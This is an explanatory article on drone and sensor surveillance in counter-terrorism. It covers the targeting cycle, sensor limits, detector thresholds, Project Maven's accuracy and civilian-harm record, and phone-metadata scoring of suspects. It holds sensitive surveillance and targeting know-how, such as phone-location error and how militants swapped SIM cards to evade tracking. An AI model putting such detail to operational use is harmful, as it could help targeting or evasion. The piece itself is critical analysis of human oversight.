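# Unmanned sensing in counter-terrorism and human oversight of lethal and detention decisions

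## How sensor data leads to a strike or a detention

Unmanned sensing systems are drones, tethered balloons, fixed cameras, ground sensors and interception devices that collect data with no person on board or beside them. In counter-terrorism, armed forces and intelligence services use them to find people they suspect of belonging to an armed group, to watch those people for hours or weeks, and to choose a moment to kill or capture them. Software now does some of the watching and sorting. Governments that use it say that people still make the final decision, and much of the argument about these systems is about how much that decision adds to what the software has already supplied.

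Detention can be a more common result than a strike, although strikes get most of the public attention. U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, reported that its forces and their partners in Syria detained more than 300 members of the Islamic State and killed more than 20 in the twelve months to December 2025, according to JNS's *US CENTCOM says ISIS operatives captured, killed in Syria*. The Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, a monitoring group, counted 203 arrests in 79 coalition operations during 2025, according to Shafaq News' *SDF detains seven ISIS members in eastern Syria*. The Observatory covered only the territory of the Kurdish-led Syrian Democratic Forces, so its count cannot be used to confirm CENTCOM's, and it is unclear from either total how many of the detainees belonged to the Islamic State.

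### The working cycle

The procedure that leads from a sensor to a strike or an arrest is called F3EAD (find, fix, finish, exploit, analyse, disseminate). American special operations forces refined it in Iraq and Afghanistan. Flynn, Juergens and Cantrell described it in *Employing ISR* (2008), where "ISR" stands for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. All three were serving officers arguing for more surveillance aircraft, so their claims of success warrant some caution, but they describe the work unusually plainly. The U.S. Army's targeting manual, *FM 3-60* (2023), repeats many of their sentences nearly word for word.

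*Find* begins with a lead, or "start point", such as a name, a phone number or a house. Informants and intercepts usually supply it, because a drone's camera covers too narrow an area to search a region. Aircraft then follow the person from place to place while analysts log each address and companion. From this the analysts build a "pattern of life", a record of his routine, and a chart of the supposed network around him. The manual allows days or even weeks for this. At the end the unit has a targeting folder and a nomination for further work.

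*Fix* narrows the person down to one place at one time and confirms who he is. Under the manual, the unit "may choose" at this point to verify the fix by other means, depending on how reliable its information is. *Finish* is the action, which may be a missile strike, a raid or an ambush. *F3EAD*, an article by two Army majors (Faint and Harris, 2012), also counts a criminal prosecution as a finish.

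*Exploit* means searching the site, questioning the people captured there and copying their phones, computers and papers. *Analyse* means turning this material into intelligence, and *disseminate* means sending it to every unit that might use it. Faint and Harris add that units often skip or shorten steps to keep up with events.

No single source is enough to identify and locate a target. An intercept can locate a phone without showing who is holding it, video can track a man without establishing his name, and an informant may know what a suspect intends but not where he is. Flynn and colleagues therefore want several sources on each target at once. The search for Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, took more than 600 hours of surveillance before an American airstrike killed him in 2006. He was the most wanted man in the country, so the figure does not indicate how much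 surveillance an ordinary suspect receives.

### One strike and one capture

On 13 March 2025 an American airstrike in Iraq's Al Anbar province killed Abdallah Makki Muslih al-Rifai, known as Abu Khadijah, whom CENTCOM (2025) described as the Islamic State's second-in-command. American and Iraqi forces then went to the site and found two dead men wearing unexploded suicide vests. They identified Abu Khadijah by matching his DNA to a sample from an earlier raid, which he had narrowly escaped. CENTCOM did not disclose which sensors had found him. In June 2026 CENTCOM announced another such strike, in northwest Syria (ABC News, *Senior Islamic State leader killed by US airstrike in northwest Syria*, 2026).

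In the second example, the finish was a capture. In 2022, troops of the American-led coalition flew by helicopter into northern Syria, near the Turkish border, and captured a man. TRT World's *US-led coalition 'detains' senior Daesh leader in northern Syria raid* quotes the coalition's statement that he was "assessed to be an experienced bomb maker and facilitator". "Assessed" is an intelligence term for a judgement that does not have to be tested in court. The same kind of judgement precedes a strike.

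The choice between a strike and a detention can come very late. In the operations centres that Flynn and colleagues describe, analysts sat beside the commanders, rewound the drone video and conferred. Their advice helped an officer decide, from the same data, whether to raid, call an airstrike, bring in another sensor or keep watching. The Army manual calls capture for interrogation "normally the preferred option", since someone who has been killed can't be questioned.

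A plan to capture someone may end in his death. According to Daily Sabah's *US, Nigeria intensify airstrikes after Daesh commander killed*, American and Nigerian forces killed Abu Bilal al-Minuki in May 2026 after what the American command for Africa called months of intelligence fusion and long-range surveillance. Both governments described him as the Islamic State's global second-in-command. The commandos first tried to take him alive, according to The Yeshiva World's *SEAL Team Six Took Part in Raid That Killed ISIS Deputy Leader*, though this is a second-hand summary of New York Times reporting.

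### How an error can return as evidence

The cycle is designed to generate further raids. The U.S. Army lists "follow on targets for immediate execution" among the products of the exploit step, so troops can use a phone or a statement from one house to raid another the same night. The raids bring in more detainees, who supply intelligence that leads to more raids.

The manual does not discuss what happens when the first lead is wrong. Suppose a faulty intercept links a shopkeeper's phone to a bomb-maker. Troops raid the shop, detain him and copy the phone. Every number in it now belongs to a contact of a "known" network member, and the shopkeeper's own file records his detention in a counter-terrorism raid. An analyst who later comes across one of those numbers sees an intercept and a seized phone, which look like two sources but both go back to the same mistake. A second source adds evidence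 only if it is independent of the first. An independent report that is ten times more likely to point to a militant than to a civilian multiplies the odds of guilt by ten, but a report derived from the first does not change them.

A raid in October 2025 suggests how hard such an error could be to spot. American forces and a local Syrian group set out to capture an Islamic State official in the town of Dumayr and killed Khaled al-Masoud. Relatives and Syrian officials told the Associated Press, in a report Newsday ran, that he had been working undercover against the Islamic State. Neither government had commented by early December, according to Arab News' *Joint US, SFA raid allegedly killed Syrian undercover agent* (2025), and the intelligence behind the raid is not public. If the family's account is right, al-Masoud's work would have required contact with militants, so a chart of his meetings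 could have looked much like a militant's.

Exploitation can also correct mistakes. The DNA sample in Abu Khadijah's case was physical evidence, independent of the judgement of whoever picked the target. But this check depends on someone reaching the site and on a reliable record of where each item came from. Even that record can be disputed. allAfrica's *U.S. Seized Largest Terrorist Electronic Intelligence Cache Since 9/11 During Nigeria Raid* (2026) reported a claim by Sebastian Gorka, a senior American counter-terrorism official, that a raid in Nigeria had yielded three times more enemy electronics than any haul since 2001. Two weeks later a Nigerian military spokesman contradicted him, saying that Nigeria had handed the material over voluntarily and that it contained information on the Nigerian forces' own past operations (allAfrica, *Nigeria Contradicts US Claim On Huge Electronic Materials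 'Captured' From Terrorists*, 2026). An analyst would interpret a file very differently depending on which account was correct.

Keith Dear, who had written on the targeting of militant leaders, made a related complaint in a comment beneath Faint and Harris's article. He thought the method's "ability to feed itself" kept it running even when it delivered less than its supporters promised.

### What software does, and what it leaves to people

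*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* (2026), a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, lists the targeting tasks that artificial intelligence now assists. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) sets out the functions of military decision software more generally. The tasks fall roughly into the F3EAD steps, though neither source follows them.

| Step | What the step produces | Tasks that software can assist |
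|---|---|---|
| Find | Nomination, targeting folder | Merging data from many sources; spotting and classifying objects and people |
| Fix | Confirmed identity, place and time | Tracking; directing further sensors to the target |
| Finish | Strike, capture or other action | Comparing courses of action; matching weapons to targets; estimating civilian harm |
| Exploit | Reports, seized data, follow-on targets | Translating and sifting messages; assessing strike damage |
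| Analyse | Intelligence assessments | Connecting new records to old ones |
| Disseminate | Updated databases | Giving all users one shared picture |

RUSI notes that the level of automation differs from task to task, and public debate often confuses three kinds of system. One is semi-autonomous sensing, in which software steers the sensor or picks out objects and people, and a person decides what to do with the result. Examples include a program that keeps a moving car in the camera's frame and the video-analysis software with which the Pentagon's Project Maven began.

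A decision support system sorts data and recommends targets, people or actions to a human who decides. One example is Israel's Lavender, which journalists have described as marking individuals in Gaza as suspected militants. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that such software can also draft the order after the decision and send it to the unit that will carry it out. They credit one system with letting 20 people in an American army corps do targeting work that took 2,000 people in 2003. That comparison concerns artillery and missile fire in conventional war, but fewer people look at each target wherever staffing is reduced in a similar way.

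An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. The Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems, which the United States fielded in the 1980s, can engage incoming missiles and aircraft this way when operators switch on automatic mode. Most armed drones used in counter-terrorism do not meet this definition, because a remote crew chooses the target and releases the missile.

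Two further terms describe the person's role. A system with a human *in* the loop acts only after someone approves, while a system with a human *on* the loop acts unless someone stops it. A Patriot battery in automatic mode has a human on the loop when an operator is watching and can intervene. Officials use the terms more loosely. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who told CNN that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the department uses autonomous capabilities, but the department's directive on autonomous weapons requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment". Neither term specifies how long the person looks or what they can see.

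### Hidden opponents and distant targets

Tanks are easier for software to detect than militants. Flynn and colleagues call the insurgent a "low-contrast" enemy, unlike airfields and warships. He wears no uniform, lives among civilians, and makes his calls amid a city's ordinary phone traffic. Sensors record what he does, but his neighbours do most of the same things, so his membership of an armed group has to be inferred.

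Many counter-terrorism strikes take place where the attacking state has no troops nearby, which removes a second safeguard. Soldiers on the ground could question a suspect, read his papers, or see that a suspected weapon is a farm tool. If nobody visits the site afterwards, the exploit step is limited to overhead camera footage and intercepts, so the sensors used to choose the target also supply most of the evidence on whether the choice was right.

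### Two bodies of law

Lyngaas reports that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no other explicit limit on where in this chain a military may use artificial intelligence. Older, more general rules apply instead.

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, rests on the Geneva Conventions of 1949, their Additional Protocols of 1977, and custom. *Distinction* requires attackers to direct force only at fighters and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. This is judged by what a commander could foresee, so the actual death toll does not settle whether an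 attack was proportionate. *Precautions in attack* require those who plan and decide on attacks to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that limit civilian harm, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be unlawful or the expected harm excessive.

Human rights law applies in peacetime and, in the view of the International Court of Justice, continues to apply in war alongside humanitarian law. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966 forbids the arbitrary taking of life. Under United Nations principles of 1990, law-enforcement officers may intentionally kill only when strictly unavoidable to protect life, so a suspect's membership of a group is never enough by itself. The Covenant also forbids *arbitrary detention*. A detention is arbitrary if it has no basis in law, and a detention with a legal basis may still be arbitrary if it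 is unreasonable, unnecessary or disproportionate in the circumstances. The authorities must tell detainees why they are being held, and detainees must be able to ask a court to rule without delay on whether their detention is lawful. These guarantees can be harder to meet when there are many detainees. In early 2026 Iraq received 5,704 Islamic State detainees from Syria, of sixty-one nationalities, and Kurdistan24's *Over 100 ISIS Targets Struck in Syria as Operations Continue* (2026) quotes an Iraqi official as saying that investigators needed "more time and information".

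The rules for a strike or detention depend on whether an armed conflict exists, and in counter-terrorism states often disagree about that. Under the usual test, a state is in an armed conflict with a group when the group is organised and the fighting is intense enough. Nigeria's Borno state, where a seventeen-year insurgency has killed thousands and displaced about two million people according to TimesLIVE's *US Africa Command kills 20 militants in Nigeria airstrikes* (2026), seems to meet this test easily. The test is much harder to meet for a lone suspect driving through a country with no fighting. Since 2001 the United States has claimed to be in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda and associated forces that can extend to other countries they move to, whereas the International Committee of the Red Cross assesses each situation on its own facts. This disagreement may determine whether a state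 can lawfully attack a militant asleep at home. Humanitarian law can permit the attack if he has a continuing combat role, subject to proportionality and precautions, while human rights law alone would require the state to arrest him if it could.

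## What unmanned sensors record and what software detects

A camera records light or heat, a receiver records radio signals, and a buried sensor records vibration. No sensor records a person's role in an armed group, so analysts have to infer it from this data. Software now makes some of the first inferences for them by marking where people and vehicles appear in an image.

### The sensors

Full-motion video is continuous video from a drone, usually of a small area. The Reaper, a large armed drone, carries daylight and thermal cameras in one stabilised turret. Its crew can follow a single car across a town and watch who gets out, but they miss whatever happens outside the frame, under a roof or before the aircraft arrived. Compressing the video for a satellite link also removes fine detail. A tracking program can keep a chosen car in the middle of the picture, but until 2017 people did nearly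 all the watching. *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes five people who stared at drone video all day and still missed a lot. Much of the public account of American military image recognition depends on *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter.

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects emit, so it works in complete darkness. It shows a warm body against cool ground, or an engine that has just been running, but not the colour of clothes or the writing on a van. At drone distances it rarely shows a usable face. Window glass and walls block most of the radiation. Contrast fades when the background is about as warm as the person, as desert ground can be on a hot afternoon. The camera adjusts its own contrast, which can make a small difference in temperature look like a large one. *Why won’t the Pentagon say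 if it’s using AI*, a newsletter article by theiceman, reports that American drones filmed their strikes on suspected drug boats with thermal cameras, and that the Pentagon has not disclosed whether software found the boats.

Wide-area imagery covers a whole town at once. Gorgon Stare, a set of cameras on a Reaper, joins many images into one picture and stores it. After a bombing, analysts can play the recording backwards and follow the bomber's car to the house it came from. Covering so much ground leaves less detail. ARGUS-IS, a related American camera, has 1.8 billion pixels. If they cover 40 square kilometres, each pixel is about 15 cm wide on the ground, and a person is about three pixels across. No team could watch a whole town, so software has to find the moving dots and link them into tracks. The cameras may take only a few frames a second, so a track can break where cars bunch at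 a junction, and the software may resume it on the wrong car. In December 2017 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw Project Maven, called training its software for Gorgon Stare the "PhD-level problem" still ahead, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017).

An airborne phone-location device imitates a mobile-phone mast. Phones in range respond with the identifying numbers of the handset and the SIM card, and the aircraft takes bearings on the signal from several points along its path. The phone should be where the bearings cross. At a distance of 5 km, an error of one degree moves the line by almost 90 m, enough to indicate the wrong house in a town. Armed forces keep the real accuracy secret. The equipment automates nearly every step up to plotting the phone on a map, and some agencies feed the records to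 software that scores people as suspects. The equipment does not record who is carrying the phone. The journalists Jeremy Scahill and Glenn Greenwald reported in 2014, citing a former American drone operator, that some Taliban leaders handed out SIM cards at random to mislead their trackers.

Aerostats are tethered balloons that hold cameras over a base or a border for days or weeks. They can record a road for longer than a drone can, but only near the anchor point and at a slant that hides the far side of walls. High winds force the crew to winch them down. Residents can see the balloon and may change their habits, which weakens any pattern of life drawn from the footage. Fixed cameras on masts and at checkpoints have similar limits, though some are close enough to supply images for face-recognition software. Kraus (2026) writes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a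 review of Manson's book, that by 2018 Maven's software was processing balloon and security-camera footage as well as drone video.

Unattended ground sensors are small hidden devices that react to footsteps, engine noise, metal or body heat. They are the most automated of these sensors and record the least. When the signal passes a preset level, the device radios an alert. Both people and animals, such as goats, can trigger it. Troops mostly use the alert as a cue to point a camera at the spot.

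### How much detail an observer needs

In 1958 John Johnson, a scientist at an American army laboratory, published a way to estimate how much image detail an observer needs. His observers looked through night-vision equipment at scale models of a standing soldier and eight vehicles and guns. He then replaced each model with a chart of black and white stripes at the same contrast and noted the finest stripes the observer could still separate. One black stripe and one white stripe make a *line pair*. The number of line pairs that fit across the target's narrowest dimension gave him a measure of detail that did not depend on the target's size or distance.

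The Johnson criteria are the average numbers of line pairs across a target at which observers succeeded half the time. A digital image needs at least two pixels for each line pair, one dark and one light. At 8 cm per pixel, a person 0.5 m wide spans about 6 pixels, or 3 line pairs.

| Task | What the observer can say | Line pairs for 50% success | Coarsest pixel for a person 0.5 m wide | Estimated success at 8 cm per pixel |
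|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Something of interest is there | 1.0 | 25 cm | Over 99% |
| Recognise | It is a man, a truck or a house | 4.0 | 6 cm | About 31% |
| Identify | He is a policeman; it is a pickup | 6.4 | 4 cm | About 10% |

The last column uses a curve that the U.S. Army's night-vision researchers later fitted to such results. If *r* is the number of line pairs available divided by the number needed for 50% success, the chance of success is r^E / (1 + r^E), where E = 2.7 + 0.7r. For recognition, r is 3.1 / 4, or 0.78, which gives a 31% chance. So the person in the example is easy to detect, but an observer will usually fail to recognise the shape as a person from its outline alone. Johnson's separate values for the soldier, 1.5, 3.8 and 8.0 line pairs, lead to the same conclusion.

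"Identify" here means to determine the type of object, as far as the observer's knowledge allows, and not a person's name or allegiance. Small objects are even harder to identify. Most of a rifle is less than 8 cm thick, so in this image it would appear as a streak one pixel wide, much like a shovel handle.

The criteria are rough even for human observers. They are based on a 50% success rate, which is far too low for a decision to kill, and they don't measure how often an observer confidently gives the wrong answer. Johnson used still targets against plain backgrounds. In real video, movement helps because a walking figure stands out and his gait suggests that he is human. But vibration, compression and clutter make the picture worse than its pixel count implies. The Army's researchers have since moved to a measure that accounts more fully for contrast.

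The criteria are a weaker guide for machine vision. Pixel size still limits the information in the image, but there is no fixed number of line pairs at which a program begins to succeed. Its performance depends heavily on its training images. It may detect a person six pixels wide in a desert like those it was trained on, but miss a person many more pixels wide in snow.

### How a detector turns frames into boxes

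An object detector is a program that draws labelled boxes on an image. To train one, people draw and label boxes by hand around the trucks, buildings and people in many thousands of pictures. The program predicts boxes and labels for the same pictures, and a training procedure repeatedly makes small adjustments to its internal settings to bring the predictions closer to the human labels. The trained program responds to whatever combinations of edges, textures and shadows went with each label in those pictures.

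The detector processes one frame at a time. Successive layers of filters pick out edges, then shapes made of edges, then larger arrangements of those shapes. At thousands of positions, the program proposes a box and gives it a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. It deletes every box that scores below a threshold. Where several boxes cover the same object, it keeps the one with the highest score. A tracking program then links the boxes from frame to frame, joining separate sightings of a vehicle into a path. In Maven's first version, according to Government Executive, a Navy and Marine Corps program called Minotaur also worked out each box's map coordinates, a job analysts had previously done by hand.

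Someone has to set the threshold, and no setting prevents both missed people and false boxes. Suppose 100 people are visible in a stretch of video. With a threshold of 0.8, a detector might draw 65 boxes, of which 60 are right. Its precision, the share of its boxes that are correct, is 92%, but it misses 40 people. With a threshold of 0.3, it might draw 180 boxes, of which 90 are right, so it misses only 10 people but half of its boxes are false. The better choice depends on the job. A crew checking for civilians near a target should want the low threshold, because the dangerous error is a missed person. A higher threshold is better for compiling a list of possible targets, where a false box is the more dangerous error.

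The confidence score is also easy to misread. Boxes marked 0.9 are right nine times in ten only if the developers have tested the scores against known answers and corrected them, and a correction that works in one place may not work in another.

Detection software is less accurate in new terrain because the associations it learned between pixels and labels no longer hold. In 2017, Shanahan gave the examples of more scrub, fewer buildings, or animals that had not appeared in the training videos. A program can mistake a bush with a long shadow for a standing man if it was trained where there were no such bushes. Snow, dust and a low sun can also cause errors by changing contrast and outlines. Bateman and Manson recount that when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the American software was not suited to snow or tanks, so engineers collected new satellite images and retrained it overnight.

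### Project Maven's record

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 to detect objects in drone video with software. Kraus writes that a colleague of the project's chief, Marine colonel Drew Cukor, had paid a start-up $120,000 for a demonstration to win approval, in which a white dot appeared each time a certain object came on screen. Google, an early supplier, did not renew its contract after employees protested in 2018. Its algorithms stayed in use after the contract ended in 2019, and another company maintained them until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work.

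The name now covers the detection algorithms and the Maven Smart System, a decision support system from the software company Palantir that puts detections, radar, intercepts and other data on one map. The system uses about 179 data feeds, according to a recent public figure given by Manson. Its first army trial, in August 2020, went rather badly, but by early 2026 every American combatant command had licences for it, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco.

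The published accuracy figures measure the algorithms, and most are old. In December 2017, a few days into the first field trial, the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time, and just over a week in, around 80%, Government Executive reported. The team had updated the algorithm six times in about eight days, so the higher figure describes software tuned to one place.

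Manson's account is much less favourable. Special operations troops in Somalia found the first version useless and disconnected it. Even after they began to find it helpful, more than half of its detections were wrong, according to Kraus. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) cites another passage from Manson's book, which puts the first models' accuracy below 30% in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%.

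These numbers may not describe the same trial. Government Executive reported that the first deployment was in the Middle East and that the training video came from there. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), citing Manson, reports that the software arrived in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in the same month, after training on footage from Somalia. It is also unclear whether "correct" means the share of boxes that were right or the share of objects the software found. In the example of the 100 people, with the threshold at 0.8, 92% of the boxes were right but the software found only 60% of the people.

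In the most recent comparison with people, from early 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts working with the army's 18th Airborne Corps, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a DeepLearning.AI news item based on Bloomberg's reporting. The item also reports that the training data emphasised deserts and that success rates fell elsewhere.

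The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the American government, took over Maven's image work in January 2023, and its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* claims high accuracy for the software. MeriTalk reports that NGA has written formal evaluation criteria and accredited two models, one of them Maven's. An official told The Cipher Brief that the delay in processing images had improved by 80% in a year. According to Breaking Defense (2025), the agency's director said in May 2025 that one unit in an exercise had cut the time from sensing to engagement from hours to minutes. Accreditation suggests that somebody now measures errors systematically, but officials have mainly released figures on speed. Image recognition has improved greatly since 2017, so figures from the first trials probably understate what Maven can do today, though by how much is not public.

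The military may not always know where it has used the software. After American airstrikes in Iraq in February 2024, a CENTCOM official said the command had been "using computer vision to identify where there might be threats", according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, died when one of the strikes hit a parked car a few metres from him, his brother told Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm from airstrikes. In late 2024 the United States accepted that the strike had "more likely than not" killed two civilians. When investigators asked what part AI had played, CENTCOM said it "did not know", according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026). Al-Rawi's death does not show that the software made a mistake, since he may have been standing near a correctly chosen car. But if CENTCOM's answer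 is accurate, the command can't work out how often strikes that used the software harm civilians.

### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept, an American news site, published a joint study of civilian harm in Somalia before and after Maven's arrival. The study follows Manson in dating Maven's arrival at Baledogle airbase, where American special operations forces were stationed, to December 2017. It uses Airwars' records of strikes attributed to American forces to compare the two years on either side of that month. The table gives the figures as Bot Mutiny summarises them, plus a row for deaths per strike calculated from the first two rows.

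| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Much of the rise in deaths came from the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but that comparison rests on only about 9 strikes in the first period and a little over 30 in the second, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

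Other changes in Somalia at about the same time could each have raised civilian deaths without any new software. Earlier in 2017 President Trump had declared part of the country an "area of active hostilities", which relaxed the requirement for strikes of near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. The relaxed rules took effect during the study's "before" period, so the comparison does not separate the old rules from the new ones.

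The number of strikes depends strongly on policy, as later years show. American forces carried out 18 strikes in Somalia in 2023, 10 in 2024 and 124 in 2025, according to *US carried out nearly 50 strikes in Somalia so far this year* (Sampson, 2026). The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 219 in Trump's first term and 51 under President Biden. The number of strikes fell while Maven was spreading through the American commands, so Maven alone does not explain the changes.

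The date the system arrived is also a poor guide to when it was used. If the troops in Somalia disconnected the first version, as Manson writes, some of the strikes in the "after" period took place while nobody was using it.

The death counts are disputed. The Intercept (2020) reported that by February 2020 the U.S. command for Africa had acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations, although its internal documents listed seven reports of harm from the first half of 2019 alone. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* later put civilian deaths since 2007 at between 91 and 167, while the United States had confirmed five. The study's two minimums add up to 104, more than Airwars' lower estimate for the whole campaign. That estimate includes only incidents that Airwars graded as fairly reported or that American forces confirmed, so the study may have included weaker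 reports.

This does not rule out that Maven caused additional deaths. The project was meant to find more targets and speed up targeting, so it could have caused deaths partly by increasing the number of strikes. Adjusting for the number of strikes would then hide part of its effect. Testing this would require a record of which strikes used the software, and similar strikes that did not for comparison. According to the study, the Pentagon rarely discloses this information, which makes drawing significant conclusions "nigh impossible". The published article includes no reply from the Pentagon. A Palantir spokesperson told the journalists that Maven's technology was critical to deterrence and to "the protection of civilians in the case of war".

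### The van at Barisha

In October 2019, American special operations forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a farm worker named Barakat was going home from an olive press with two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Most of the American surveillance was on the compound. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, the Intercept's version of the study, Shabibi (2026) reports that Maven's software detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters fired on the vehicle. Both of Barakat's friends died, and he lost his right arm.

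The U.S. military rejected Barakat's claim of civilian harm. After an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

Manson's book first revealed Maven's part in the strike. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the book, also reports that American forces used Maven in the Baghdadi operation. The account of who was in the vehicle comes from Barakat, who spoke to NPR.

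If both accounts are right, the detector correctly found a vehicle that people had overlooked. An accuracy test would count this as a success, yet a less capable detector might have missed the van, and the two men might have lived. The box contained no information about the men inside, and a van near the hideout of the most wanted militant in the world could have held either reinforcements or labourers on their way home.

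### The case that machine vision reduces harm

The main argument for the software is that it can notice what people overlook. During a live American raid, one of Maven's algorithms picked out someone hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen, Kraus reports. *Point, click, destroy* describes a test on recorded video in which a person took 40 seconds to notice a man and the software took less than one second. A program that finds a hidden fighter that quickly could also find a child walking towards a target in time for a crew to call off the strike. The Maven Smart System can also outline schools, hospitals and other no-strike sites on its map.

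Supporters cite the American drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021. Maven was not used in the strike, and a member of the Maven team later claimed that the ten would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. The claim has some merit, because an Air Force review found that the video showed a child near the car about two minutes before the launch, though the child was hard to notice unless someone was looking for one. But the analysts had also spent hours mistaking an aid worker's errands for a bomber's preparations, and software that labelled people and vehicles would not have corrected that mistake.

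Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former officials who blame the bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, on analysts who overlooked new walls and a separate entrance in satellite pictures. Software that compares images over time might have prevented this error.

Most of these claims come from people who built or ran such systems, and each describes a single case chosen afterwards. A Google engineer who opposed the company's contract complained that those who promise to save lives "don't really specify how". Kraus thinks her complaint is easy to answer for an individual strike, where software may spot a civilian whom the crew missed. He thinks the net effect on civilian deaths is unclear, partly because faster targeting may lead commanders to strike more often. A fairer test would run the current software on stored video from many past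 strikes, including ones that killed civilians and ones that did not. It would count the civilians the software found in time, the civilians it missed, and its false detections. The Pentagon has the recordings for such a test but has not announced any results.

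## How software picks out a suspect

An image detector labels a shape "person" or "vehicle", and a phone locator shows where a phone is. To treat someone as a member of an armed group, an analyst has to infer from this who the person is and what he does for the group. The analyst can do this for a single suspect by patiently studying his movements and calls. American and Israeli intelligence agencies have also built software that scores people across whole populations on how closely they resemble known militants.

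### From a phone to a person

A mobile network logs the phone number, the identifying numbers of the SIM card and handset, and the mast that carried each call. The user's name has to come from another source. An informant may supply the number, an analyst may recognise a voice on an intercepted call, or the phone may be located every night at the house of a man already under suspicion. Registration records help only where people buy SIM cards under their own names.

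Any of these links can become wrong when the owner sells the phone, lends it to his brother or changes his SIM card. An anonymous source who leaked American drone documents in 2015 described analysts discovering, months or years later, that a phone they had linked to a target had been his mother's all along. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the Israeli military uses in Gaza and concluded that a phone is a poor stand-in for a person, particularly in a war, when people change numbers and devices at short notice. A wrong link can do more damage than a missing one, because every trip and call made with the phone is then added to the wrong man's file.

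### Routines and contacts

Once a phone has a presumed owner, its records show where he sleeps, whom he calls and when he departs from his routine. Analysts compare this "pattern of life" with how they expect someone in a particular role in the group to behave. The leaked slides in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) describe a comparison that the US National Security Agency (NSA) drew up to identify couriers in Pakistan.

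The NSA had a rough outline of a courier's route "as described by the targets". Analysts searched bulk call records from Pakistan's main phone companies for anyone who had gone from Peshawar to Lahore or Faisalabad and back within a month. They checked whom the traveller called on arrival, whose phones were near the same mast at the time, and whether a second phone had made the whole trip with him. Other signs included frequently changing SIM cards or handsets, switching the phone off, using it only for incoming calls, travelling overnight and visiting airports.

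Each sign has innocent explanations. A trader may make the same trip every other Sunday, and in Pakistan, where the caller pays, someone short of phone credit may only receive calls. Requiring several signs together flags fewer people, but how many fewer depends on how often ordinary people show the same combination.

A contact network adds the links between phones that call each other. NSA analysts considered a traveller more suspicious if his phone was "one or two hops" from a suspect's, meaning he had called the suspect or shared a contact with him. If every phone has 50 contacts, up to 2,500 phones lie within two hops of one suspect. A call from the suspect to a garage or clinic can put all its other customers within two hops. According to the slides, analysts should repeat the procedure with the phones it turns up, some of which may belong to innocent people.

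### Signature strikes

In a signature strike, the attacker makes the same inference about people whose names it does not know. By most accounts the CIA began such strikes in Pakistan in 2008. The signature might be armed men training at a compound or a convoy of fighters heading for the Afghan border.

Some signatures, such as firing a mortar, are hostile acts in themselves, and the person's identity doesn't change that. Others consist mostly of who a person is with and where. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones*, a legal commentary, points out that direct participation in hostilities depends on what a person does, and warns that relying on phone data could replace this test with one based on association.

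In March 2011 an American drone struck a gathering at Datta Khel, in Pakistan's North Waziristan, and killed about 40 people. Survivors and Pakistani officials said most were elders and other local men who had met to settle a dispute over a chromite mine. American officials, speaking anonymously, said the dead were militants. In a district with many militants, a large meeting of local men could look much the same from the air as a meeting of militants.

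A compound can also match the signature when some of the people inside do not. In January 2015 a strike on an al-Qaeda compound near the Afghan border killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. The White House later said that hundreds of hours of surveillance had shown no sign of either hostage. An al-Qaeda leader also died in the strike, so the judgement about the compound was correct, but the surveillance had not established who was inside.

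The frequency of these strikes is uncertain. *Deadly Algorithms*, an article in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, described them as "recently terminated" during Barack Obama's presidency, before the strike that killed the hostages. *Killer algorithms*, an opinion piece in The Jordan Times, claims that they make up most American drone strikes, but the United States has not published a breakdown.

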